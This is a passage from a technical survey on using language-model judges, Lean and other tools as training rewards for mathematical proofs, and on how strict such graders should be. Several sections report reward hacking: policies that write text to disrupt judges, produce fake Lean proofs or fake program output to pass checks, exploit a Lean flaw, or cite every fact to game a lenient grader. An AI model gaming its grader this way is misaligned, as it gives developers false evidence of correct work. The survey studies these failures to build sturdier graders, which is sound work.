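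Counting a judge's failure as an acceptance would be worse, because the policy could earn rewards by writing text that disrupts the judge's output. Ignoring the failed judge has a similar weakness, since text that disrupts the strictest judge would leave only the lenient ones. Kohli replaced 28 unreadable answers with random ones. This is harmless in a study with thousands of judgments, but in training a random verdict would sometimes reward a wrong proof.

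A grader should record whether each call accepted the proof, rejected it or returned no verdict. If a call returns no verdict, the grader can repeat it, and if that doesn't work, leave the proof out of the update instead of giving it a zero. Developers should track these failures by judge and by proof length. A judge that fails far more often than the others probably has a software problem, and a sudden increase in failures on the policy's newest proofs may be a sign of exploitation.

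### Which rules have supplied a training reward

Most of these rules have been tested only on finished proofs. The table shows how each project used its rule.

| Rule | Project | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of three judges' scores | MiniMax's M3 | Training reward for proofs |
| Eight reviews must accept | Intern-S2 textbook training | Training reward for proofs |
| Eight passes must accept | Kong and colleagues | Scoring a benchmark |
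| Any objection rejects | Huang and colleagues | Fixed tests and revising proofs |
| Eight of 12 calls must accept | Naik and colleagues | Fixed tests |
| Average across different models | NVIDIA's verifier study | Choosing among eight proofs |
| Three model families must accept | Xu and colleagues | Deciding whether a search had succeeded |

Neither of the two proof-training projects in the table compared its panel with a single judge while keeping everything else the same. Shao and colleagues trained their proof writer on their verifier's score, and describe combining many analyses only for other purposes. Their search, for example, ranked proofs by the average of 64 analyses and stopped early only when a proof passed all 64.

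Averaged votes have been used as a training reward outside proof grading. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training two models to debate, with a judge that picks the winner eight times. A debater that wins six of the eight votes gets a reward of 0.75. Averaging is meant to smooth out random variation in the judge's choices.

For proofs, averaging judgments could make exploits easier to learn. If two of eight judgments accept a worthless proof, its average score is 0.25, and GRPO reinforces it as strongly as a perfect score if every other attempt gets zero. The policy can then improve the exploit gradually, gaining one more acceptance at a time. Under the pessimistic rule, the exploit gets no reward until all eight judgments accept the proof, which makes it harder to discover. But a correct proof also gets no reward if one judgment rejects it, and too many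 such rejections can leave the policy with little to learn from.

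## Can proof assistants and other tools check what a language model cannot?

Language-model judges tend to miss the same errors, so adding more of them helps only up to a point. A proof assistant or an algebra program fails in different ways. In hybrid grading, the proof stays in ordinary language, a language model picks out claims that a tool can check, and the grader combines the tool's results with the model's own reading. In the most detailed test so far, this mainly reduced false rejections and did not reduce false acceptances. A language model also has to translate each claim for the tool, and if the translation is wrong, the tool can correctly verify a statement that differs from the one in the proof.

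### What each tool can settle

Lean can prove a claim or its negation once the claim is written in Lean's language. A computer algebra system can confirm an identity or a finite calculation. A counterexample search can refute a general claim but can't prove one. A literature search can show whether a cited theorem exists and whether its conditions are the ones the proof assumes.

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) describes a checking system that runs the Wolfram Language, MATLAB and Lean on every claim in a mathematical text. It records each result as confirmed, refuted, inconclusive or an error. A claim counts as refuted only if a tool finds a counterexample or proves the negation. The system also distinguishes general proofs from numerical evidence, which a grader could easily confuse.

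*Albilich* (2026) presents a system for mathematical research that uses search results only as leads. Before a proof can rely on a source, the system has to record the theorem's exact statement, location and conditions, and how the theorem implies the claim. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark in theoretical computer science, similarly compares cited results with their sources before three GPT-5.5 calls vote on the proof.

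Albilich also saves the code and output of its algebra sessions, but its verifier doesn't rerun the code. That may be fine for a research assistant, but in training a policy could earn reward by inventing output, so a grader should run every computation itself.

### How FaithSieve gets from a proof step to a verdict

*FaithSieve*, from August 2026, describes a system that uses Lean to find the first error in a proof. It works in seven stages:

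1. A language model splits each written step into smaller moves and notes the assumptions and the goal before and after each move.
2. It rates how suspicious each move looks, from 0 to 1. The system then examines the earliest move rated above 0.6, along with up to six moves before it.
3. The model turns each of these moves into an explicit claim. A case split, for example, becomes the claim that the cases cover every possibility.
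4. Purely numerical claims go to SymPy, an algebra library for Python. For the rest, the model writes a Lean statement and repairs it until Lean can read it.
5. A semantic check compares the Lean statement with the original claim. If they differ too much, the model revises the statement.
6. An agent tries to prove the statement in Lean if the move looked sound, or its negation if the move looked suspicious. The result is "passed", "refuted" or "inconclusive", and running out of time counts as inconclusive.
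7. The system reports the earliest step with reliable evidence against it. If there is none, a language model weighs all the results and either accepts the proof or names a risky step.

One proof in the paper correctly derived 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14, but then concluded that a = 4/3. The system kept the equations as assumptions and proved in Lean that a is not 4/3. The paper's explanation says the right value is 4/5, but doubling the second equation and adding it to the first gives 30a = 48, so a = 8/5. This mistake doesn't affect the Lean result, which only rules out 4/3.

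The semantic check in stage 5 gives each translation a faithfulness score:

$$S = \sqrt{S_{\text{premises}} \times S_{\text{conclusion}}} \times S_{\text{overall}}$$

All the terms lie between 0 and 1. The first two measure how fully the Lean statement preserves the claim's assumptions and conclusion. The third averages five ratings of matters such as whether the objects are the same, whether an implication runs in the right direction and whether the statement is trivial. Because the terms are multiplied, perfectly preserved assumptions can't make up for a wrong conclusion. Some faults, such as proving the converse, block a statement whatever its total score.

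### Fewer false rejections, but not fewer false acceptances

The FaithSieve team tested the system on 350 olympiad-style proofs in algebra and number theory and 200 university-level proofs, all written by GPT-4o and labelled by experts. The table compares FaithSieve with the same model judging the whole proof directly. Exact accuracy, unlike binary accuracy, requires the right step number.

| Proofs and model | Binary, direct | Binary, FaithSieve | Exact, direct | Exact, FaithSieve |
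|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad, GPT-5.4 | 88.3% | 93.7% | 72.3% | 81.4% |
| University, GPT-5.4 | 87.0% | 92.5% | 75.0% | 84.5% |
| Olympiad, Qwen3.5 9B | 76.0% | 89.1% | 53.7% | 74.0% |
| University, Qwen3.5 9B | 76.5% | 78.5% | 61.0% | 69.5% |

With GPT-5.4, FaithSieve improved binary accuracy only by accepting more correct proofs. On the olympiad set, the number of correct proofs rejected fell from 33 to 14 out of 153, but each method accepted 8 of the 197 wrong proofs. On the university set, the number of correct proofs rejected fell from 22 to 9 out of 130, while the number of wrong proofs accepted rose from 4 to 6 out of 70. Used as a reward, FaithSieve would reject fewer correct proofs, but these results give no reason to think it would be harder to fool.

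The direct judge was also a weak baseline, because its prompt told it to reply with only "correct" or a step number, without writing out its reasoning. A fairer comparison on the university set used two critics and an adjudicator. They reached only 76.0% exact accuracy, so FaithSieve's advantage there probably isn't due only to the direct judge's prompt.

Tests that removed parts of the system show that Lean helped GPT-5.4 more than the small Qwen model. On the olympiad set, splitting the proof and reviewing the moves in ordinary language gave GPT-5.4 an exact accuracy of 73.4%, against 81.4% for the full system. The same change took Qwen from 53.7% to 71.1%, and formal checking added only about three more points. When the team loosened the faithfulness check, GPT-5.4 fell to 70.9%, slightly below the direct judge, so formal evidence about the wrong claim can be worse than none.

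### Checking research proofs block by block

Lean can only check claims about objects it has definitions for, and much of research mathematics isn't in its libraries yet. Pseudo-formalization, which Barkallah and colleagues proposed in May 2026, uses the structure of a formal proof but keeps ordinary language. It divides a proof into modules, each with premises, a conclusion, an argument and two kinds of links to other modules. One kind records which results the module uses, and these links can't form a loop because that would make the argument circular. The other kind records which definitions and assumptions the module inherits, so the proof can introduce a vector space once and use it in several lemmas.

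When the judge checks a module, it also has to confirm that the conditions of every borrowed result hold. Each check covers one module, so a longer proof doesn't make the individual checks longer.

Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on research mathematics using AI-written proofs from the FirstProof challenge that expert referees had reviewed. They kept 16 proofs on which the referees agreed, 13 of them seriously flawed and 3 essentially correct. The flawed proofs contained 24 distinct errors. A method got credit for finding an error only if it described what was wrong and GPT-5.5 judged that the description matched a referee's.

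GPT-5.5 also served as the judge. It could search the web and was told to look up cited definitions, check that cited results applied and try to find counterexamples. A separate check confirmed that the proof addressed the assigned problem. In a single run, the modular method found 66% of the errors, and 77% of its objections were right. An ordinary judge with the same tools found 54% of the errors, and 76% of its objections were right. With repeated runs, the modular method found 71% of the errors, while the ordinary judge barely improved.

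The difference is about three errors in a single run, so it is encouraging but fragile. Both methods had web search and counterexamples, so the comparison doesn't measure the value of either. The results also count errors, not proofs, so they don't give a false-acceptance rate. A method that misses nearly a third of the errors might still reject every flawed proof, or it might accept several.

### When a program supplies the reward

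A tool can replace the judge entirely if the task is narrow enough. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to refute false statements. They removed one condition from each of several thousand undergraduate theorems and had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a short Python program for each resulting statement. The Qwen model proposes a counterexample as a line of code, and the program checks whether the counterexample meets the remaining conditions and makes the conclusion fail.

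One theorem gives a degree-four polynomial as the simplest with √a + √b as a root, provided that a, b and ab are not squares. When the requirement that a not be a square was removed, the policy proposed a = 1 and b = 2 as a counterexample. This works because 1 + √2 is a root of x² − 2x − 1, which has degree two.

A check takes about 0.13 seconds. Nine hours of training on one consumer graphics card raised the policy's success rate from 30% to just under 50%. To test the programs' reliability, one of the researchers reviewed 177 of their decisions on answers from trained models. Of the 101 answers the programs accepted, 99 were valid counterexamples, and of the 76 they rejected, 74 were invalid.

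In two of the four disputed cases, the program accepted a wrong answer: one met the remaining conditions but left the conclusion true, and the other described an algebraic object incorrectly. In the third, a valid answer failed because the prompt gave the wrong name for a Python object. In the fourth, the statement was still true without the removed condition, and the program marked the policy wrong for correctly giving no counterexample. Zouak and colleagues traced none of these to a faulty program, although it is hard to see how a sound program could accept an answer that leaves the conclusion true.

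Accurate programs didn't make the reward safe, though. The team compared a reward that gave partial credit for each condition met with one that depended only on the outcome. Under the published formula, an answer gets the full outcome reward whenever it makes the conclusion fail, even if it breaks another condition. Before training, about 30% of the policy's test answers made the conclusion fail, and about 30% were valid counterexamples. After training with the outcome reward, those figures were 59% and 50%, so about 15% of the answers that would have earned full reward were wrong. A simple fix is to require every condition to hold.

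Partial credit caused a different problem by teaching the policy that a bad counterexample was better than none. On a separate set of true theorems, where the right response was to give no counterexample, the policy trained with partial credit succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 66% for the one trained with the outcome reward.

These programs check counterexamples, not proofs. In a proof grader, they could help reject a false lemma, but failing to find a counterexample wouldn't show the lemma was true.

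### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

The main danger in hybrid grading is that the tool proves a different statement from the one in the original proof. For example, the original statement may cover all real numbers, while the Lean version assumes they are positive. Lean may accept that version even though the original statement is false.

FaithSieve's semantic check lets many such changes through. Two experts reviewed 135 of its Lean statements and found 20 unfaithful, 13 of which the check had accepted. Of those 13, six were trivial or empty, five had added or stronger assumptions, and five had weaker conclusions, with some statements in more than one group. The check also rejected 10 of the 115 faithful statements. In this sample, it raised the share of faithful statements only from 85% to 89%.

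*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) combines several checks. One model compares the Lean statement with the original, and another translates it back into English so that a judge can compare the two versions. A numerical test looks for values where the Lean statement and the original disagree. A final test looks for vacuous proofs, which succeed only for reasons such as contradictory assumptions. Any serious mismatch blocks automatic acceptance. The numerical and vacuity tests are especially useful because they don't depend on a model's judgment, though numerical tests suit formulas better than abstract claims.

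Even a faithful theorem statement does not show that the written argument is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the proof in ordinary language. If the Lean statement is right, the theorem is still proved. But a grader has to judge the argument that the policy wrote, and a strong prover might prove the theorem in a way that avoids a gap in that argument. FaithSieve therefore checks small steps instead of the final theorem.

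Training could make these problems worse, because the policy would learn which claims translate into something easy to prove. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports a similar failure in programming. The policy had to write programs that met formal specifications, but some were so weak that it could satisfy them without writing the intended algorithm. Sometimes it called a helper function that already contained the answer.

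The checking software can also have loopholes. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that a policy trained to write Lean proofs learned to produce fake proofs that passed the checks. The team built a parser to detect the tricks, repaired the reward and resumed training from step 80, which largely stopped the cheating. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B had also exploited a flaw in Lean 4.9.0. A grader should therefore at least reject Lean proofs that contain placeholders or unapproved axioms, as the system in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* does.

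### Failure to formalize is weak evidence of an error

A Lean proof can fail even when the mathematics is right, because the model chose the wrong command or left out a detail that a human reader would supply. *LeanPRM* measured how often this happens. Models wrote each proof in ordinary language and Lean at the same time, without seeing Lean's response, and another model classified the first failure as mathematical or formal. Claude Opus 5 then reviewed samples of the failed steps without seeing the labels. It judged 103 of 120 steps labeled as formal failures to be sound, as well as 26 of 60 steps labeled with the two most common types of mathematical error.

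*From Sorry to QED* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's Lean proof that failed at a step a mathematician would accept at once. The step was that an odd function f with a continuous derivative satisfies f(x) = ∫₀ˣ f′(t) dt, which follows because f(0) = 0. Lean rejected the proof because the model hadn't shown that the derivative met the technical conditions for integration. The paper's system leaves such gaps open, checks the rest of the proof and asks a mathematician, in ordinary language, about the gaps. It completed 28 of 30 difficult proofs, while five automated systems together completed at most 9. But a training run can't consult a mathematician thousands of times per step, and asking a language model instead would bring back the errors that Lean was meant to prevent.

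*LeanSide* (2026), which checks students' proofs, marks a proof as incomplete if the assembled Lean version doesn't compile. To make this workable, the developers tested it on full-credit answers from past exams and added lemmas wherever the prover failed. Adding lemmas this way is practical for one course but much harder for thousands of varied training problems.

A grader should therefore not treat an inconclusive result as a rejection. Ignoring the result is also risky, because a policy could increase its reward by moving doubtful claims into passages that no tool can check. The safest choice is probably to return inconclusive claims to a strict judge and track how often they occur. If their share rises during training, the policy may be learning to avoid the tools.

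### Gaps in coverage and the cost per proof

Tools cover some kinds of mathematics much better than others. With GPT-5.4, FaithSieve had an exact accuracy of 100% in linear algebra but 60% in convex analysis, although the convex analysis set had only 30 proofs. FaithSieve's olympiad set leaves out geometry and combinatorics, where arguments often rely on diagrams or on ways of counting that are hard to express in Lean. The system also closely checks only the moves its language model selects, which were about a third of the moves in the olympiad proofs. In an audit of 25 wrong proofs, the selected moves included the first error in 23.

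The compute and time FaithSieve needs would be a serious obstacle in training. With GPT-5.4, it used about 125,000 tokens per proof, 137 times as many as the direct judge, and each attempt to prove a claim in Lean could take up to ten minutes. Grading a training step with 2,048 proofs would take about 256 million tokens, compared with less than 2 million for the direct judge.

A developer could run the tools less often by sending them only proofs that a judge has already accepted. This would make grading more accurate if the tools caught errors the judge had missed. FaithSieve and the direct judge each accepted eight wrong olympiad proofs, but the published totals don't show whether they were the same eight. If they were different proofs, requiring both methods to accept would remove many false acceptances.

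Another option is to use Lean once, before training begins. *LeanPRM* used Lean's labels to train a 4-billion-parameter verifier that reads only ordinary language. This raised the verifier's balanced accuracy on human-graded olympiad proofs from 53.8% to 66.4%, while the same training on an older set of human labels raised it to 57.0%. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 85.4% without special training, so the small verifier is far less reliable, though it is cheaper.

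### No known use as a reward for informal proofs

As of early December 2026, no published training run appears to have used a hybrid grader to reward mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. Neither FaithSieve nor pseudo-formalization has supplied a training reward. LeanPRM used labels from Lean to reward a verifier, but it did not use that verifier to train a proof writer, which it left to future work.

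*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, September 2026) is the closest case since August. It used a logic solver to reward reasoning about short puzzles. For each step, the policy gives the facts it uses, the conclusion and the rule that connects them. The solver checks whether those facts contradict the negation of the conclusion. If they do, the conclusion follows, and later steps can rely on it.

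A step scores 1 if it passes every check, 0.3 if the conclusion follows but the rule is misapplied or the step makes no real progress, 0.1 if the conclusion doesn't follow, and 0 if the format is invalid. Only steps that the final answer depends on get credit when it is correct, which reduces the incentive to add irrelevant steps. The method improved answer accuracy on three sets of puzzles with all four models tested.

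This shows that tool-checked steps can work as a reward, but the puzzles avoid the hardest part of proof grading, which is translating the proof into formal language. Their premises come with formal versions, and the policy writes its steps in a structured form that the solver can read. For an ordinary proof, the grader would have to formalize both the premises and the steps, and any translation error could let an invalid step earn reward.

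## How strict should the grader be?

Developers can make any grader stricter or more lenient. On hard problems, where most attempts are wrong, it should usually be strict, because even a small false-acceptance rate can mean that most rewarded proofs are wrong. But a grader that rejects nearly everything leaves the policy with little to learn from. The best evidence on this trade-off comes from arithmetic, programming and other tasks where correctness can be computed exactly, and some of it seems to favour leniency.

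### A worked case

Suppose a policy makes 10,000 proof attempts, of which 200 (2%) are correct and 9,800 are wrong. A lenient grader that accepts 90% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones accepts 180 correct proofs and 490 wrong ones, so only 27% of its rewards go to correct proofs. A stricter grader that accepts 60% of correct proofs and 0.5% of wrong ones accepts 120 correct proofs and 49 wrong ones, which raises that share to 71%.

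GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, so the spread of accepted proofs across problems also matters. The table assumes 16 attempts per problem, each with a 2% chance of being right.

| Outcome for a group of 16 | Lenient grader | Strict grader |
|---|---|---|
| No proof accepted | 33% | 76% |
| At least one right proof accepted | 25% | 18% |
| Only wrong proofs accepted | 42% | 6% |

The policy learns nothing from a group with no accepted attempt, and three quarters of groups are like this under the strict grader. Most of this loss is harmless, because 72% of the groups contain no correct proof. The strict grader misses a correct proof somewhat more often than a more lenient one, but it almost eliminates groups in which only incorrect proofs are rewarded.

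The strict grader doesn't necessarily train the policy faster, though. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how random grading errors affect GRPO. The key quantity is

$$J = \text{share of right attempts accepted} - \text{share of wrong attempts accepted}$$

The policy improves if J is positive, drifts if J is zero, and gets worse if J is negative. The average advantage of a correct attempt exceeds that of an incorrect one by J/√(q(1−q)), where q is the share of attempts the grader accepts. This gap is 3.4 for the lenient grader and 4.6 for the strict one.

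That formula assumes very large groups. In groups of 16, the strict grader's average push towards right proofs is about 18% weaker than the lenient grader's, because many of the strict grader's groups have no effect. Under Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the spread of scores, it is 30% weaker. If grading mistakes were random, the lenient grader would therefore be slightly better here.

The case for strictness depends on the grader's mistakes not being random. If the 490 wrongly accepted proofs share a feature that the policy can reproduce, the false-acceptance rate will rise above 5% during training. Strictness also matters more on problems that the policy can't solve, where every acceptance is a mistake. The lenient grader rewards at least one wrong proof in 56% of the groups of attempts at these problems, compared with 8% for the strict grader.

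### Training against graders with known flaws

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a grader is wrong in a known way. The task was to explain access decisions rather than write proofs. A set of rules determines whether an AI agent's action, such as sending an email that contains personal data, is allowed or blocked. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, receives the rules, the situation and the decision, and writes a few sentences explaining which facts led to the decision.

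The researchers could compute each explanation's quality exactly because there are only 124,416 possible situations, few enough for a program to find every smallest set of facts that settles the decision. The true score combines precision, the share of the cited facts that belong to such a set, with recall, the share of such a set that the explanation covers. The researchers trained the policy for 150 steps against the exact score and against seven kinds of degraded grader, recording the true score throughout. The true score was 0.731 before this training. Where the table gives two scores separated by "and", they come from two runs.

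| Grader | Flaw | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Checks only that the cited facts settle the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Recall only | Ignores irrelevant facts | 0.692 |
| Decision only | Ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Random errors | Misreads 5%, 15% or 30% of the facts | 0.821 (5%), 0.678 and 0.648 (15%), 0.641 (30%) |
| Coarse categories | Confuses similar facts | 0.844 and 0.806 |
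| Outdated rules | Lacks one access rule | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Language model | Uses a Claude model to find the cited facts | 0.865 |

In the first sufficiency run, the grader's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to cite nearly every fact, because a long enough list always settles the decision. One explanation got full marks although five of the eight facts it cited were irrelevant. The explanations also became slightly shorter, so a length limit would not have caught the exploit.

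The decision-only grader, a pass/fail check, gave no signal in 137 of the 150 steps. The prompt already contained the decision, so every attempt in a group usually passed. A grader that accepts everything can therefore stop the policy from learning, as can one that rejects everything.

Arunkumar and colleagues call a grader optimistic if it overestimates quality on average and pessimistic if it underestimates it. They also measured how often each grader preferred the worse of two explanations. At the same rate of these ranking errors, and after adjusting for steps that gave no signal, optimistic graders did about 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones. The researchers therefore advise developers to "bias pessimistic when forced to choose."

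This supports strictness only indirectly, because the pessimistic graders in the study were noisy, outdated or based on a language model, and none simply applied a stricter standard. Some also did serious harm. The policy trained with a pessimistic grader that misread 30% of the facts ended as low as the policies that learned to cite everything.

The main pattern appeared again when the team repeated the experiment with different software and two base models. In all ten new runs with the sufficiency grader, the policy ended below one trained on the exact score, and in seven the difference exceeded two standard errors. The decision-only grader again gave no signal in most steps (113 of 150). Optimistic graders were again more harmful, by a factor of 3.2, but the uncertainty range is 1.0 to 10.5.

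The size of the damage did not replicate. The sufficiency grader had lowered the policy's performance by about 0.22 in the original runs but by only 0.02 to 0.10 in the new ones, and the team could not explain the difference. On 14 real access policies, the task was so easy that training had little effect, and no grader did measurable harm.

For proofs, the closest parallel to the sufficiency grader is probably a marking scheme that gives points for required statements and deducts none for false or irrelevant ones. A policy could raise its score under such a scheme by listing every statement that might be relevant.

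### Why some experiments favour leniency

Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained two small Qwen models on grade-school arithmetic and randomly flipped some of the grader's verdicts, varying the rates of false acceptance and false rejection separately. They report that false rejections did more harm than false acceptances. A formula fitted to 108 runs of the larger model predicts that accuracy is highest with no false rejections and a false acceptance rate of about 30%.

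Mitsuhashi and colleagues' own formulas weaken this claim. For the larger model, the formula also predicts that a grader with 27% false rejections and no false acceptances would beat a perfect grader by nearly as much. For the smaller model, it predicts that false acceptances do more harm than false rejections. They ran each setting only once, and they urge caution about the 30% figure.

There is better evidence that false rejections do harm. *TinyV* (2025) examined answer checkers for short-answer mathematics, which often reject right answers written in an unexpected form. According to *Checking the Checkers*, which draws on 58 studies, having a small model recheck rejected answers raised average accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5% in the *TinyV* experiments.

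*Checking the Checkers* resolves much of the disagreement by separating errors the policy can learn to trigger from random ones. Random errors mostly slow learning, though they can also lower the final result when training time is limited. False acceptances that the policy can trigger may halt its progress or make it collapse, even if they are rare at first. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

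Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, show the contrast within one experiment. Their policies learned to add and subtract decimal numbers under graders with deliberate flaws:

- One grader rejected right answers in a common mathematical format. The policy stopped using the format and eventually did about as well as with a perfect grader.
- Another accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and the policy stopped improving well short of what it could otherwise have achieved.
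- A third accepted any response containing the word "python". The policy began to write fake program output, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a perfect grader.

The grader that accepted near misses is the most relevant to proofs. A lenient proof grader also passes work that is almost right, and producing more of that work may be easier for a policy than closing the last gap. The format result is more reassuring about strictness, but a policy can easily change its formatting. If a proof grader rejects every valid argument of a certain type, some problems may have no acceptable solution. *Checking the Checkers* notes that false rejections covering a whole domain can also stop progress.

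Some false acceptances do little harm because the policy can't learn to trigger them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training with ordinary programming tests, which let some wrong programs pass, to training with repaired tests. The faulty tests raised the training reward by about 8 points but hardly changed accuracy on new tasks. Each fault affected only its own task, so the policy found no trick that worked across tasks.

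The difficulty of the problems also matters. Suppose a grader accepts every right answer and 30% of wrong ones. If the policy is right 60% of the time, as is plausible for grade-school arithmetic, 83% of the rewards go to right answers. If the policy is right 2% of the time, only 6% of the rewards go to right answers. A result from easy problems can therefore be a poor guide to grading olympiad proofs.

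### Should developers maximize J or precision?

In the worked case, the lenient grader has the higher J (0.85 against 0.60), while the strict grader has the higher precision (71% against 27%). *Checking the Checkers* lists the choice between J and precision as an open disagreement, in which Rad and colleagues favour J and *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* favours precision.

The experiments don't settle how strict the grader should be. In programming tests by Rad and colleagues with J fixed at 0.3, a policy scored 16.0 when most grading errors were false rejections, 14.6 when most were false acceptances, and 20.8 with an accurate grader. Strictness had a small advantage even though the errors were random.

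Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also varied the two error rates separately, but they explain that their design can't show which error is worse. They applied each kind of error to a whole group of attempts at once. If all the correct programs in a group fail, or all the incorrect ones pass, every attempt gets the same reward, so both errors remove the training signal in the same way.

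Their tests with real judges are more informative. Two Qwen models with 4 and 30 billion parameters each accepted over 90% of correct programs, but the smaller one had lower precision. The policy trained with the smaller judge peaked at 0.704 and then declined, while the one trained with the larger judge reached 0.871, close to the 0.900 from running the programs. Accepting most correct programs was clearly not enough, but precision may not be the whole reason for the gap, because each judge had only one run and the judges differed in other ways.

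For proofs on hard problems, precision seems the better goal, because language-model judges tend to make mistakes in patterns that a policy can learn. The grader must still accept enough correct proofs for the policy to learn from them. *OS-Themis* (2026), which describes a grader for agents that operate software, recommends the same compromise. Once the grader accepts enough good attempts, it should reject a few more of them if that prevents a larger number of false acceptances, but a grader that is too strict makes learning slow and unstable.

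### Ways to make a proof grader stricter

No published study seems to have trained the same proof-writing model against both lenient and strict versions of one grader. Researchers have measured how strictness changes a grader's error rates on finished proofs, but its effect on training has to be inferred from those rates and from results on other tasks.

The prompt is the easiest thing to change. The more demanding prompt in NVIDIA's verifier study raised precision but made the judge reject most correct proofs. Wording is a crude control because a developer can't predict how far a phrase such as "reject any gap" will move the two rates. What the prompt is strict about also matters. The stricter ProofBench prompt, for example, mainly enforces the marking scheme.

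If a grader collects several judgments of each proof, the developer can easily adjust its strictness by changing how many must be favourable. The strictest setting, pessimistic aggregation, requires all of them to be. Suppose 2% of attempts were correct. At the error rates of NVIDIA's 16-judgment panel, a pass mark of 12 would give only 5% of the rewards to correct proofs. Requiring all 16 would raise that share to 26%, but the panel would then accept only 19% of correct proofs. At some point, improving the judge helps more than raising the pass mark.

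The score scale can make a grader more lenient than it looks. DeepSeek's verifier gives 0.5 to a proof with minor errors, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so a lone 0.5 among zeros gets the same advantage as a lone 1 would. Scoring the flawed proof 0.5 instead of 1 matters only when the group also contains a better proof. With scores of 1, 0.5 and six zeros, the advantages are 2.33, 0.90 and −0.54, so training still reinforces the flawed proof, but less than the correct one. A developer can avoid reinforcing flawed proofs by scoring them 0, or can reinforce them less by not dividing by the standard deviation, which would at least halve the advantage of a lone flawed proof.

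Developers who train their own judge can also build strictness into its reward. Shao and colleagues rewarded their verifier with 1 minus the distance between its score and the expert's, which penalized overrating and underrating a proof equally. Under that rule, a verifier choosing between 0 and 1 maximizes its expected reward by accepting any proof that is more likely right than wrong. Doubling the penalty for overrating would raise the required probability to two thirds. This change is untested, but it would set the threshold for acceptance more directly than a change of wording.

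### Should the grader get stricter during training?

Starting with a lenient grader gives a weak policy more rewards, and Qu and colleagues suggested tightening the penalties as the policy improves. But if the grader's error rates stayed the same, leniency would do the most harm at the start. In the worked example, 27% of the lenient grader's rewards go to correct proofs when 2% of the policy's proofs are correct, compared with 89% when 30% are correct.

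A grader's error rates change during training. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study outside reinforcement learning in which a verifier rejected 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. A policy also has more time to find exploits as training goes on. Tightening the grader later is reasonable if the developer checks the false-acceptance rate on the policy's recent proofs instead of following a fixed schedule.

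A developer can also keep a strict grader from the start and make more attempts per problem. In the worked case, a group of 24 attempts under the strict grader has the same chance of having a right proof rewarded as a group of 16 under the lenient one. The chance of a wrong proof being rewarded is 11% for the strict grader's group and 55% for the lenient grader's. Writing and grading the extra proofs takes 50% more compute. Larger groups also helped in arithmetic experiments by Mitsuhashi and colleagues, but did not fully make up for a bad grader.

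### When the grader invents errors

A grader told to find faults may report some that don't exist. An invented error can make it reject a correct proof. It can also lead the grader to give an incorrect proof the right score for the wrong reason, and ordinary accuracy tests won't reveal that mistake.

Shao and colleagues recognized that their first training method let the verifier invent flaws. They rewarded the verifier for matching the experts' scores, so on a flawed proof it could earn full reward by giving the right score and making up the flaw. Invented flaws matter most when the criticism is also used for something else, such as guiding revisions, because the policy may then change a sound step and leave the real error in place.

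Their remedy was meta-verification, a second check on the verifier's criticisms. The team trained another model, the meta-verifier, on expert ratings of the verifier's analyses. It rates each analysis on whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. The team then multiplied the verifier's reward by this rating, so an analysis with the right score but invented problems no longer earned full reward.

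The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The analyses were of actual proofs, but the meta-verifier rated their quality, and it had also supplied part of the training reward. Some of the gain could therefore reflect analyses tailored to the meta-verifier's scoring, and new expert ratings would be a better test. The unchanged accuracy also suggests that meta-verification made the criticism more trustworthy without making the score a better reward for the proof writer.

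Shao and colleagues used the same idea to reward the policy for reporting mistakes in its own proofs. The policy had to assess each proof after writing it. The proof's score made up 76% of the reward, and the remaining 24% depended on whether the assessment gave the right score and described real problems. A policy that wrote a worthless proof and rated it perfect got no reward, but one that correctly explained the fatal flaw could get 0.24.

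This can give the policy something to learn from even when a strict grader rejects every proof in a group. However, the policy mainly learns to recognize its own errors, and GRPO reinforces the whole response, including the failed proof.

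## What do deliberately planted errors reveal about a grader?

Developers can find out which errors even a strict grader misses by deliberately adding errors to correct proofs. They then know the type and location of each error in advance. These tests show that a judge reading a whole proof misses unstated assumptions much more often than wrong arithmetic. However, there is little evidence that graders that do well on these tests are harder to exploit when a policy trains against them.

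### How a planted-error test works

The tester takes a correct proof, changes one thing, confirms that the changed proof is wrong, and gives both versions to the grader. The example below is a proof that n³ − n is divisible by 24 whenever n is odd.

| Step | Original proof | With a planted flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1) | Unchanged |
| 2 | Since n is odd, n − 1 and n + 1 are consecutive even numbers. One of them is divisible by 4, so their product is divisible by 8. | Since n is odd, n − 1 and n + 1 are both even, so their product is divisible by 8. |
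| 3 | One of any three consecutive integers is divisible by 3. | Unchanged |
| 4 | Since 3 and 8 have no common factor, n³ − n is divisible by 24. | Unchanged |

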